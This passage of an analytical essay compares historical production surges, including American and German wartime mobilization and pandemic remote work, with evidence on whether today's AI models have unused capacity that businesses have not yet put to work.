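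The Controlled Materials Plan, which the board announced that November, was simpler. It covered only steel, copper and aluminum. Seven agencies, including the Army, the Navy and the office in charge of civilian supplies, submitted their needs, and the board divided the expected supply among them. Each agency then divided its share among its main contractors, who passed part of theirs to subcontractors. Every share carried a number that worked like a ration ticket, and mills shipped metal only for orders that had one. Because the board controlled the total amount allotted, an agency that wanted more tanks had to give up something else. In the fourth quarter of 1943 the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, over a quarter more than the expected supply, and the board allotted 16.9 million.

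The plan probably came too late to cause the surge in production, though many historians have credited it. The board began it on a trial basis in April 1943 and made it compulsory in July, when munitions output was already at 86 percent of its wartime peak. Agencies also left some of their tickets unused, which suggests that metal was no longer desperately scarce. Nathan himself had predicted in October 1942 that the plan would have little effect on the 1943 targets. It may have helped less visibly by giving agencies months of notice that they would have to trim their programs. Landon-Lane and Rockoff give more weight to the time firms needed to build plants and to coordination through ordinary buying and selling, an explanation that fits the monthly figures better.

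### Finding the workers

In November 1942 Nathan warned that if the armed forces reached 7.5 million by the end of 1943, industry would need 4 million workers beyond the normal labor force. Employers had already hired many of the unemployed, so they relied more on women, teenagers and older people who were new to factory work.

Some workers had to move. The Pacific Coast gained 1.8 million people from other regions between April 1940 and November 1943, and one estimate is that 780,000 moved to the Los Angeles area in the four years to April 1944. Rockoff attributes the migration mainly to high wages, though Americans had been moving west for generations and many may have used the war as an occasion to go. The government supplied housing and other services, often late, as at Willow Run.

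Total hours worked peaked in the summer of 1943. Searls had opposed extending the working week beyond 48 hours because he expected people to work less efficiently and miss more shifts. He also thought cost-plus contracts encouraged firms to waste labor. So by mid-1943, the contracts that had brought firms into war work were probably making the labor shortage worse.

### The costs of haste

Shipyards welded hulls instead of riveting them because welding was faster and easier to teach. But a crack in a welded hull can run from one plate to the next, where a riveted joint might have stopped it. In January 1943 the new tanker Schenectady broke almost in two at its dock in Portland, Oregon, in calm weather. In Thompson's figures for Calship, faster production came with a higher risk of fractures, which suggests that such accidents were partly a result of speed.

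Rushing production also wasted materials. A report to the Planning Committee found that 73 percent of the steel that went into making 22 types of aircraft engine ended up as scrap. By the time Willow Run could deliver its first model of the B-24, the design was out of date, and the Army used most of those planes for training. The government was also cutting civilian production by $1 billion a month at one point, according to a wartime report in Time, and manufacturers under price controls dropped their cheapest lines, so poorer families had to buy more expensive goods.

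### Which conditions mattered most

The dates of several projects show how long the work took even when money was plentiful.

| Project | Decision | First results | Full volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammunition plants | Summer 1940 | 1941 | Late 1943 to 1944 |
| Willow Run | February 1941 | September 1942 | Spring 1944 |
| Texas pipeline | July 1942 | February 1943 | After its extension to the East Coast |
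| Synthetic rubber | September 1942 | May 1943 | 1944 |

Mobilization needed a buyer with almost unlimited demand, but that was not enough. Congress gave the Army more than $34 billion before Pearl Harbor, more than the country had spent on all of the First World War, and the services could not spend the funds as fast as Congress provided them. The money helped most when the government paid for factories before it needed their output, which no private firm had reason to do.

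The government's legal power to stop civilian production was the next most important factor. It was much better at this than at directing war production. Landon-Lane and Rockoff looked for changes in the growth of munitions output and found that most kinds began to grow faster in January 1942. The exception was combat and motor vehicles, which included trucks that the Army could take straight from civilian production lines. So Pearl Harbor seems to have made the most difference where manufacturers had to build or convert plants first. Part of the January increase came from plants that were just opening, and the ban on car production did not take effect until February. Still, carmakers seem unlikely to have given up a profitable business without the ban.

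Spare labor let the country expand its factories and armed forces together, and the economy could not have grown as large without it. It probably did less to speed up mobilization. In 1941 manufacturers often lacked tools and completed plants even though people were still looking for work, and converting a busy factory could be quicker than reopening a closed one.

Skills transferred unevenly. Managers from food and soap companies could run a shell-filling plant after a few months, but Ford took three years to apply its car methods to bombers at full scale. Reuther's proposal faced the same problem. According to *Debate; Reuther Plan*, Detroit in late 1940 lacked some of the machine tools and skills that aircraft needed, and when Ford began making aircraft engines the next year, its workers struggled with the finer tolerances. General manufacturing experience helped everywhere, but firms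 reached volume production sooner when the new product was closer to their old one.

The United States also had time to mobilize in the Second World War. In the First, it had a government eager to buy and a central board to direct industry, but production would not have peaked until 1919 or 1920, and American troops fought with British and French weapons. In the Second, the country had foreign orders and two years of rearmament before Pearl Harbor, and it did not fight its largest land campaigns until long afterward. Military planners had expected mobilization to take 18 months, but it took three and a half years from Roosevelt's call for 50,000 planes to the peak of the economic effort in November 1943.

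## How other sudden surges compare

Epoch AI's April 2026 article on robots compares the American mobilization with other wartime surges. It shows how fast production of six products grew before and after a war suddenly made them urgent. A figure of 1.25 in the table means each year's output was 1.25 times the previous year's. The last column shows growth after the shock divided by growth before it.

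| | Before, per year | After, per year | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.24 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.74 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.45 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| Drones steered by onboard camera, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

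Epoch AI's range of 1.4 to 2.2 times covers only "the most comparable cases," which Epoch does not name. The two ends match Soviet tanks and American fighters, so the range seems to leave out the drones, which fall below it, and synthetic rubber, which is far above it. The width of the range matters because growth compounds. After three years, a speed-up of 1.4 times leaves output 2.7 times as high as it would have been, and a speed-up of 2.2 times almost 11 times as high.

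It makes sense to leave out rubber because American firms made almost no synthetic rubber before the war, and any serious production looks explosive when it starts near zero. The case for leaving out drones is weaker, since they are a recent example and the only one in which small workshops did much of the early work. But an industry that went from workshops to more than 2 million drones a year must have grown much faster than the 32 percent annual figure, which may be low because it covers the whole world.

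The range also depends on how the change in growth is calculated. Drone production went from growing 11 percent a year to growing 32 percent, so its growth rate nearly tripled. The growth rate of American tank production only a little more than doubled, from 157 to 347 percent. Annual averages also hide how growth varies from year to year. *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (Harrison, 2000) reports that Soviet output of tanks and self-propelled guns nearly quadrupled from 6,600 in 1941 to 24,700 in 1942, then stopped growing, with 24,000 produced in 1943.

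A bigger limitation is that these figures count only finished goods, so, as with the fan workshop's weekly total, we cannot tell from them how much of a surge came from latent capacity. All six cases also come from wars. Epoch AI kept satellites, weight-loss drugs and pandemic shortages in its notes as more distant comparisons. It does not know whether the wartime record is too optimistic or too pessimistic a guide for robots.

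### Speer's armaments miracle

Germany's armaments boom is the most famous example cited to show that better management can release capacity. Albert Speer, Hitler's architect, became armaments minister in February 1942, and by July 1944 his ministry's index of arms production had more than tripled. Many historians credited Speer, arguing that he raised output by cutting the number of weapon types, making firms share their methods, and replacing cost-plus contracts with fixed prices, which let firms profit from saving labor and materials.

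Part of the growth in the German "armament miracle" comes from the index's starting point. The ministry set its index at 100 for January and February 1942, months it chose because output was low, according to *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005). The index rose from 97 in February to 129 in March, too soon for Speer to have changed much in the factories. Production in July 1944 was two and a half times its March 1942 level. The index also counted weapons from occupied countries and aircraft that firms had only repaired.

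All of 1941 had been a poor year too. *BIOS 17, Item No. 28* records a 1945 interrogation of Rolf Wagenführ, a statistician who had worked on the index. He said that Germany cut some arms production after defeating France, and again in the second half of 1941, when it thought it had beaten the Soviet Union. Reversing those cuts would have raised output without any gain in efficiency. In *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II*, Scherner and Streb (2016) revised the figures for output and labor productivity and found no break in 1942. Production expanded continuously apart from a slump in 1941, which they attribute to temporary disruption from moving work to outside suppliers and adding equipment.

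The evidence is most detailed for aircraft, which made up about 40 percent of German arms production. Budraß and colleagues used the annual audits of seven firms that made up roughly half the industry. Most of these firms worked on the Ju 88 bomber. The Air Ministry switched to fixed prices in 1937 and told the firms in 1938 to concentrate on a few types. Junkers, which designed the Ju 88, showed the other firms how to build it. So the main reforms Speer got credit for were already under way in this industry before the war, and his ministry did not control aircraft production until March 1944.

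Three of the firms averaged 100,000 working hours per Ju 88 in October 1939 and about 15,300 in August 1941, six months before Speer took office. Across all seven, value added per worker grew by 17.3 percent in both 1938 and 1939, by 9.2 percent in 1940, and by less than 4 percent a year in 1942 and 1943. After 1941, most of the extra aircraft came from more workers and equipment. Much of that equipment was in place early. Scherner (2010), in *Nazi Germany's preparation for war*, dates the start of a huge industrial investment boom to 1936–37 and finds that most of the investment went into preparing industry for war.

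Workers' individual practice can't explain much of the fall in hours, because Junkers lost between a fifth and a third of its employees every year. As at Boeing's Seattle plant, managers seem to have improved the way the work was organized. Siebel, one of the smaller firms, needed nine workers for the final assembly of a Ju 88 in 1941 and 2.2 in 1943, after it introduced assembly lines. *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (Budrass, Scherner and Streb, 2009) gives outsourcing as the other main source of productivity growth.

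Fixed prices probably helped too. A firm kept any cost savings as profit until the ministry next cut the price, and Junkers's profit on each bomber rose between price cuts and fell after each one. Budraß and colleagues suspect that Junkers sometimes held back an improvement until a new price took effect. But American aircraft plants also improved quickly, mostly under cost-plus contracts, so fixed prices can't have been essential.

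Many of the additional workers were forced to work. Harrison reports that German war production employed half a million foreign laborers and prisoners of war in 1941 and 3.5 million in 1944, when they made up a third of the munitions workforce. At Heinkel's plant in Oranienburg, more than half the manual workers in March 1944 were concentration camp prisoners.

The German armaments index last rose sharply between February and July 1944, from 231 to 322. The historian Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction*, attributes two-thirds of this to aircraft, whose production a new staff under Speer's ministry had just taken over. But even a simple fighter took six months to make, so much of the increase came from the Air Ministry's work in 1943, when it obtained 560,000 more workers. The new staff made a 72-hour week normal and relied heavily on concentration camp labour. Prisoners at Flossenbürg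 made parts for Messerschmitt fighters, and at least 20,000 people were killed there and in its subcamps. Speer told journalists in June 1944 that he had moved capacity from tank production to aircraft. Tooze told the interviewer Laurence Rees that the production records were genuine until the autumn of 1944, when the ministry began adding extra weeks to the months to keep its curves rising.

Germany probably did have some latent capacity. In the figures Harrison uses, output per worker in munitions fell by a quarter between 1939 and 1941, then more than doubled by 1944. These figures predate Scherner and Streb's revision and may exaggerate both the fall and the rise. The number of weapon types is better evidence. The German armed forces wanted specialized weapons and kept changing them, so in January 1944 factories were making 42 types of aircraft, compared with 18 in the Soviet Union. Speer's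 ministry then cut the number of aircraft types to five.

Soviet industry produced less per worker than German industry before the war, and the Soviet Union lost much of its territory to the invasion. Yet Soviet arms output was within 5 percent of its peak by the end of 1942, a year and a half before German output began to level off. Harrison attributes this to the mass production of a few sturdy designs. He also fitted S-shaped growth curves to five wartime mobilizations, and the American one was the steepest. Germany's output rose so gradually that it hardly fitted such a curve. He concludes that Speer's reforms, if anything, returned production to the trend of late 1939 and 1940.

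### The American aircraft program of 1917–18

The United States entered the First World War in April 1917 with plenty of money and a strong car industry, but its army had two airfields and 55 training planes. In June the government announced plans for a fleet of 20,000 planes, and in July Congress appropriated $640 million to build it, according to Bradsher's *Penguins Don’t Fly*. When a senator asked Newton Baker, the Secretary of War, in August 1918 whether American forces in Europe were using any American-made combat planes, Baker said he did not know.

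Two engineers, one from the carmaker Packard, designed the Liberty aircraft engine in five days in the spring of 1917, but producing it took much longer. Ford, Packard and Buick were among the companies that built it. According to *American Aircraft*, a newspaper report from April 1918, manufacturers had finished only 262 of the 22,000 engines on order, and four had gone overseas. The need for new materials also slowed the work. The army put more than 27,000 men into forests and lumber mills to supply spruce for airframes, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *WWI Production*, and farmers had to plant 100,000 acres of castor beans for engine oil.

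Carmakers had the right skills for engines, but nobody in the country had much experience building combat planes. Officials ordered 3,000 French-designed SPAD fighters from Curtiss in October 1917, then canceled the order in December and decided to buy fighters in France, according to Roads to the Great War (2022). The main American-built combat plane was the DH-4, a British-designed bomber. One of its makers was Dayton-Wright, a company founded in 1917. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, Edward Deeds, the officer in charge of procurement, had helped found the company and gave it contracts for more than 4,000 planes, which led to charges of favoritism.

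Organization explains some of the delay. The Committee on Aircraft Investigation told President Wilson that the navy had succeeded with its much smaller program because it already had people who could run production. The army divided authority over aircraft until August 28, 1918, when Baker put one man in charge, as a Senate committee had recommended in April.

The First World War ended too soon for the American aircraft program. The United States fought for 19 months, as long as Willow Run needed to finish its first bomber in the next war. The first squadron of American-built planes crossed the front lines on August 2, 1918, and output of both the DH-4 and the Liberty engine was rising steeply when the fighting stopped in November. The Doughboy Foundation's *American Failure* (2022) reports that 4,846 DH-4s had been delivered by then and that the government canceled another 7,500.

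Michael Taint, a retired Air Force officer writing for the history site From Balloons to Drones, argues that the program suffered mainly from unrealistic expectations. He seems right about the factories, but not about the SPAD order or the months of divided authority. If the war had continued into 1920, Americans might now remember the program as a success that started slowly.

### Remote work and telehealth

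When Covid-19 closed offices in March 2020, millions of Americans started working from home within days, using laptops and internet connections they mostly already had. In 2019 Americans had worked about 7 percent of paid full days at home. The share reached about 60 percent in the spring of 2020, according to surveys that the economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis began that May. By 2023 it had fallen to a little over a quarter, and it remained there at the end of 2024.

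Many people clearly could have worked from home before they did. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37 percent of American jobs entirely from home. In 2015, Bloom and three colleagues published an experiment at Ctrip, a Chinese travel company, which let randomly chosen volunteers from its call center work at home for nine months. The home workers' performance rose by 13 percent, and they quit half as often as the volunteers who stayed in the office, but few companies followed Ctrip's example.

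Habit and reputation held back remote work more than any law did. Managers doubted that people would work hard unsupervised, and employees worried that asking to stay home would make them look lazy. It was awkward for one person to join by video when everyone else was in the room. The closures solved that problem by making everyone switch at once. Barrero, Bloom and Davis think remote work lasted because it went better than people expected, because the stigma faded, and because workers and firms had already bought the equipment and learned to use it.

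Nearly two-fifths of the increase in home working remained in 2024. Most people who still worked remotely came into the office on some days, and far fewer stayed home all week. It is less clear that the change increased output. In a later trial at the same Chinese company, employees who worked at home two days a week were happier and quit a third less often than their colleagues, but produced about as much.

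Rules mattered more in medicine. Before the pandemic, Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, generally paid for a video appointment only if the patient lived in a rural area and traveled to an approved clinic to take the call. Doctors usually needed a license in the patient's state, and privacy rules discouraged them from using ordinary video apps. In March 2020 the government waived most of Medicare's limits and told doctors it would not penalize them for using apps such as FaceTime in good faith. Medicare telehealth visits rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020, according to the Department of Health and Human Services. Telehealth's share of Medicare primary care visits rose from 0.1 percent in February 2020 to 43.5 percent in April.

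The spring peak overstates patients' demand for telehealth, because many of them could not see a doctor in person. Nearly half of Medicare patients used telehealth in the second quarter of 2020, but only about one in eight did in the last quarter of 2023. Its use lasted best where treatment is mostly conversation. In 2020 telehealth made up a third of Medicare visits to mental health specialists, compared with 3 percent of visits to other specialists. Congress permanently removed the rural restriction for mental health care. It extended most of the other waivers only for limited periods, and they lapsed for six weeks during the government shutdown of autumn 2025.

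### Four questions about each surge

| | Was the capability there? | What blocked it? | What removed the block? | Did the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American munitions, 1942–44 | Partly; few arms plants | No large buyer; carmakers were busy | War orders, public money, a ban on civilian cars | Some plants and industries |
| Synthetic rubber | Yes, but few plants | Natural rubber was cheap | Loss of imports, public money | Yes |
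| Soviet tanks | Yes | Low prewar output | Invasion, long runs of a few designs | Yes, through the war |
| Drones and shells, war in Ukraine | Largely | Small peacetime orders | War orders | So far, while the orders last |
| German arms, 1942–44 | Largely, from investment since 1936 | Cutbacks, too many weapon types | A longer war, forced labor, fewer types | No |
| American aircraft, 1917–18 | For engines, not for planes | No experienced makers, divided authority | Time and one-man control, too late | No |
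| Remote work | Yes | Habit and stigma | Office closures | In part |
| Telehealth | Yes | Payment rules and habit | Waivers and fear of infection | In part, mostly in mental health |

The speed of each surge depended most on what was still missing. Remote work and telehealth spread within weeks because homes and offices already had the equipment, and people could adjust their habits while using it. Where firms needed plants, machine tools or new designs, as in 1917, the first results took a year or two.

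The changes that lasted were the ones people still wanted once the emergency was over. Americans kept buying synthetic rubber, but civilians had no use for B-24 bombers. Remote work survived at a few days a week, which both employees and managers found tolerable. The peak of a surge is therefore a poor guide to how much useful capacity was unused beforehand. The level it settles at is a better guide, although it also reflects what people learned during the surge.

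### The surges nobody remembers

Historians and forecasters mostly study surges that happened. Every case in Epoch AI's table sped up, and a shock that left production flat would have been unlikely to attract attention. If there were also six shocks with no speed-up, the median would fall from about 1.7 for the six known cases to 1.1 for all twelve. Nobody has counted such shocks, so the typical figure is unknown, but 1.4 to 2.2 is probably too high.

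Some famous production successes included periods of failure. Harrison cites Richard Overy's finding that early in the war the German aircraft industry added 50 percent to its workforce but produced only 15 percent more finished planes. Budraß and colleagues found that productivity rose in those years at the seven firms they studied, so the number of finished planes may understate the industry's performance. Still, an observer at the end of 1941 would have had little reason to expect the surge in output that followed.

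The pandemic also produced failures. Schools moved online in the same weeks as offices, with much the same software. American test scores fell sharply, and most schools went back to the classroom when they could. Shopify, which makes software for online stores, expanded on a bet that the pandemic had permanently moved shopping online five or ten years ahead of schedule. In July 2022 it laid off about a tenth of its staff because the bet had been wrong.

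Hindsight also affects the answer to the first question in the table, because it is easy to assume that the capability was there all along if the surge succeeded, and missing if it failed. Evidence from before the shock, such as the synthetic tires of 1934 or the Ctrip experiment, is a better guide.

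## The case that today's AI is unused capacity

Companies and researchers are collecting evidence that AI has unused capacity, though no surge in output has yet shown whether it does. Many of them believe that AI systems can already do far more work than people give them.

In *The Overhang* (September 2026), Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, argues that two models already on sale, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, were good enough to transform much of the economy without any further progress. He thinks they can reliably do weeks of human work if somebody guides them well. As evidence, he describes his own projects. Astra turned Zork, a text-only adventure game from 1977, into a three-dimensional one. Fable reconstructed the novelist Umberto Eco's Milan library from a dozen videos, photographs of the bookcases and two catalogs, recognizing about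 5,000 of the books and putting them in position on the shelves. When Mollick asked Astra for a film trailer for his new book, it built an animated scene in Blender, complex 3D software that he hadn't known it could operate.

These projects show how much one capable person can get from the models. They are weaker evidence about the economy, because nobody was paying for the library or the game, and mistakes did no harm. Mollick admits that the results have plenty of flaws. He also chose the projects, and he knew the material well enough to see where the AI had gone wrong. He thinks this kind of knowledge is why some people get much more out of AI than others. If he is right, most users are held back partly by a lack of expertise, which is harder to supply than access to the models.

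### Two kinds of overhang

Mollick, like many forecasters, calls this unused ability a capability overhang. In writing on AI risk, including Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the older phrase "hardware overhang" instead describes a world that has more than enough computing power to run a human-level AI but does not yet have the program. Once somebody wrote the program, its owners could run a great many copies at once.

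A hardware overhang exists when nobody has yet discovered how to use the available machines well, and it ends when someone does. In a capability overhang, some firms already use a better method that others have not copied. Only a capability overhang counts as latent capacity.

OpenAI took up the phrase in late 2025. Fidji Simo, its head of products, wrote in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that models could do far more than most people experienced, and that the leading AI company would be the one that turned research into useful products. In January, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defined the overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Three days later, its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defined it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users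 use them. A company that earns nothing from the most advanced tools, even though its employees use them all day, has a large overhang by the first definition and almost none by the second.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in this argument because it sells the AI it wants people to use more. In the January 18 essay it noted that heavy users use seven times as much thinking power, "and thus 7x more compute power." George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the company's program for governments, launched the report in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026), where he also announced more services for governments. Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objected that the extra use would mainly benefit OpenAI, which the company had not mentioned. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had made a similar argument shortly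 before, and The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* described the message as models being more capable than the people using them.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, also talks about a capability overhang. According to Microsoft's *Five ways we’re confusing AI capability and AI reality*, he told developers, company founders and journalists in San Francisco in June 2026 that models are "more capable than the things we're using them for." But he warned them not to assume that better models would bring fast deployment everywhere. He expects old software, regulation and the slow pace of organizations to remain obstacles however good the models become. Microsoft would profit from fast deployment, so his doubts about it deserve more weight than OpenAI's enthusiasm.

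### What models could do and what people use them for

The most widely quoted measurement is observed exposure, which Anthropic published in March 2026. Anthropic makes the Claude models and has the same commercial interest as OpenAI. It estimated that language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, while Claude covered 33 percent in practice.

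The 94 percent figure is based on a 2023 study in which Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues rated the tasks that make up each job in O*NET, an American database of around 800 occupations. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could let people do it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if they would also need software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. Anthropic averaged the scores, giving more weight to tasks that take up more of the working day and to occupations that employ more people.

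To calculate the 33 percent, Anthropic counted a task as covered if it had a high enough rating and appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude. Tasks that users hand over entirely get full weight, and tasks they do with Claude get half. Suppose a job has four tasks of equal length, and a language model could speed up all of them. Claude does one alone, helps people with two and isn't used for the last. Theoretical exposure is 100 percent and observed exposure is 50 percent, although people do only a quarter of the work without AI.

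The half weights therefore make the gap look larger than the amount of untouched work. So does counting only Claude use, because a task for which programmers use only ChatGPT counts as uncovered. But a task counts as covered once enough people use Claude for it, even if most people in that occupation never do. So the 33 percent measures how many kinds of work Claude has reached, and the share of working hours that involve Claude could be much lower.

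The theoretical ratings also reflect what language models could do in early 2023, and models have improved a great deal since. This hardly affects computer work, where the score was already close to the maximum, but it probably makes the ratings too low for many other jobs. The more serious weakness is that the ratings are judgments about speed, and nobody tested a model on each task. A task can score 1 even if a person still has to check every line of the result.

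People mostly use Claude for the tasks raters expected it to help with, since tasks with a score of 0.5 or 1 account for 97 percent of the use Anthropic observed. But this is little evidence about the tasks people do not bring to Claude, some of which may be harder than they looked. Anthropic gives the example of authorizing drug refills and passing prescription details to pharmacies. It thinks the task's score of 1 is right, yet it has never seen Claude do the task. Legal restrictions, the need for special software or the need for a person to verify the prescription could each explain why.

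The 33 percent is also an average over very different jobs. Computer programmers have 75 percent coverage, the highest of any occupation, so the other computer and mathematical jobs must average somewhat less than 33 percent. Most of the gap on this measure has already closed in programming, where AI tools are most mature.

Anthropic's later work suggests that the real ceiling is lower than 94 percent. In January 2026 Anthropic had already reported that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer, and that estimates of exposure changed once it allowed for failures. For its June report, Anthropic (2026) asked about 9,700 Claude users what share of their work AI could do today entirely on its own, and linked their answers to their usage records. The answers were generally higher than observed exposure for the users' occupations and lower than theoretical exposure. That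 would put the true share between the two, though the respondents used Claude regularly and about 30 percent worked in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of American workers.

People with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year. When asked what AI would never be able to do, they most often mentioned judgment, context and dealing with people. Experienced workers might be defending their own importance, but they also know parts of the job that newcomers haven't seen yet. As of mid-November, the June report was the latest full round of the index.

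### How long people let an agent work

Another approach is to measure how much freedom people give an AI system when they use one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) did this for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running programs and editing files, as well as answer questions. Anthropic timed each turn, which lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

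The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. But Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes at the end of September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

The time Claude ran rose smoothly, even though Anthropic released new models in those months. If users had already been giving Claude all the work it could handle, each better model would have let it run longer almost at once, and the increase would have come in steps. The steady rise suggests that users were gradually learning to trust an ability Claude already had. Anthropic calls this unused ability a deployment overhang. The published figures are seven-day averages, which would blur a sudden jump but not hide it.

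The evidence is only suggestive, because the length of a turn also depends on how fast the model works, how well the software around it is designed and what users ask for. The longest turns became shorter after mid-January, as the number of Claude Code users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more limited work tasks. According to the newsletter Latent Space, turn lengths then recovered with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. That looks more like the jump with a new model that the argument rules out.

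The study also found that new users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users had not simply stopped watching, since they interrupted in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic sorted the reasons Claude stopped by itself. Claude lacked a password or other access in 12 percent of cases and was seeking approval to act in 11 percent. So in almost a quarter of these stops, Claude needed access or approval and was not struggling with the task.

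The June report found a similar effect when the model stayed the same. Users gave Claude Sonnet more freedom in Claude Code than in the ordinary chat window. A blog post took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and one prompt in Claude Code. Some of this difference reflects who chooses to use Claude Code, but a product's design also affects how much of a model's ability people use.

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That figure measures how long a task would take a human, while Anthropic's 45 minutes measures how long Claude actually ran, so comparing them doesn't show that people were using only about a seventh of Claude's ability. If a programmer needs five hours for a repair that Claude finishes in 20 minutes, METR would count a five-hour task and Anthropic a 20-minute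 turn, though nobody held Claude back. METR's tests also have no users who interrupt and no real consequences, and a model that fails at a task half the time may be a poor choice for doing it unsupervised.

This evidence comes mainly from software, which accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through Anthropic's service for outside developers. No other field accounted for more than a few percent. Programmers can run code to see if it works, but Anthropic points out that in law, medicine or finance, checking an answer may take as much effort as producing it, so trust may grow more slowly there.

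### Heavy users and typical users

OpenAI's best-known figure, from its January report, compares subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, who all pay for the same service. A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user. Reasoning tokens are the pieces of text a model generates while working through a problem before it answers.

This shows that people use ChatGPT very differently, but not that typical users are missing much. Heavy readers borrow many times more library books than typical readers, which doesn't mean that typical readers need seven times as many. Many subscribers may simply have few hard questions. A model can also use many tokens to reach a wrong answer. OpenAI concedes that the figure does not measure what the tools could do at their best, but argues that the true gap is larger, since its own employees average 15 times as much as the typical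 Plus user.

Other figures in the report are less dramatic but more convincing. Among active ChatGPT users whose employers paid for it, 19 percent had never used its data analysis, 14 percent had never used its reasoning models and 12 percent had never used it to search the web. These people had access, and they may not have known what else the product could do.

OpenAI has since moved on to comparing companies, using all the text its models generate. The table gives the main comparisons.

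| | Heavy users | Typical users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 report | Plus subscriber at the 95th percentile | Median Plus subscriber | 7 |
| Earlier company study, 2026 | "Frontier" firms | Typical firms | 3.5 |
| August 2026 report | Top 10 percent of firms | Middle 10 percent of firms | 8.3 |

The company figures don't form one series, because the 3.5 comes from OpenAI's *Introducing B2B Signals*, which grouped firms differently from OpenAI's newer *Enterprise signals*, published in August. By the newer method, the ratio rose from 2.6 in January to 8.3 in June. The gap between leading and typical firms did widen, but part of the increase comes from the switch to agents, which generate far more text per task than a chatbot does. By June, the agent Codex produced 64 percent of all the text that OpenAI's corporate customers generated.

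The companies all had access to the same models, so something else must explain the difference between them. OpenAI credits the leading firms with connecting agents to company data and sharing good methods among employees. Those firms may also have more work that suits AI. OpenAI reports in *From assistance to execution* (2026) that American public companies that bought its products had more assets, more workers and more research spending than those that did not. If there is a reserve of unused capacity, companies have started to draw on it, and use is spreading quickly beyond programmers. The number of weekly Codex users in corporate legal departments grew 108-fold between February and the summer, from a small base, while the number in engineering grew fivefold.

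Employees of the AI companies are further along in adopting AI than anyone else. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Employees produced more as they adopted new tools, but reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even those in nontechnical jobs half the working week. In October, *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2026) reported that 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions at the company came from agents waiting for a person. Anthropic has few of the usual obstacles to using AI, and its bottleneck is now human attention.

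### What has to be true

Today's AI is unused capacity only if its abilities carry over to ordinary work and something other than a lack of ability is keeping people from using it.

As evidence of AI's ability, OpenAI cites its own test of 1,320 specialized tasks from 44 occupations. GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, did about 70 percent of them as well as experts in the field, and current models are better. But the test's tasks come with clear instructions and all the necessary files, unlike most jobs. Complete paid projects and the results companies get from AI are harder tests. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, told Axios in January that Claude struggles most with the most complex tasks people bring to it (*Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, 2026).

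Some obstacles to using AI are clearly separate from its ability, such as a law about prescriptions, a missing password or a feature that nobody has noticed. The need to check AI's work is harder to classify, and it may be the most important obstacle.

Suppose a lawyer takes four hours to write a contract. An AI system can draft it in minutes, but about one draft in ten contains a serious mistake, which could be anywhere, so the lawyer needs three hours to check it. The system "can do" the task by most of the measures above, yet it saves only about one hour out of four. If a junior colleague does half the checking, the lawyer saves more time, but the firm does not. Suppose a newer model makes so few mistakes that half an hour of checking is enough. The firm then saves about three and a half hours without changing anything else. The extra saving comes from the better model, so it was never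 unused capacity in the old one.

Many of the delays that people blame on human attention could be of this kind. Some of the checking is habit or a legal requirement and would continue even if the models never made mistakes, while the rest is a reasonable response to their mistakes. None of the measurements separates the two, so they can't show how large the reserve is, but together they make it hard to believe that there is none.

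The gap may also exist partly because the abilities are new. Scott said in June that much of what he was building with coding agents had not been possible the previous November. An ability that is seven months old may be little used because most people have not tried it yet. In that case the overhang would be real, but it would also be a normal delay, lasting as long as models improved faster than people could adjust to them.

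Adjusting to AI often takes more than learning to use it. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI.

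## The case that organizations set the pace of AI

Many economists and computer scientists think that the slow step in putting AI to work is getting organizations to change. On this view, the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for closes only as fast as firms change their methods, workers learn new skills and governments rewrite their rules. Better models would do little to speed up these changes. They usually cite electric power as the precedent, which took about forty years to make American factories much more productive.

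### Electric motors in old factories

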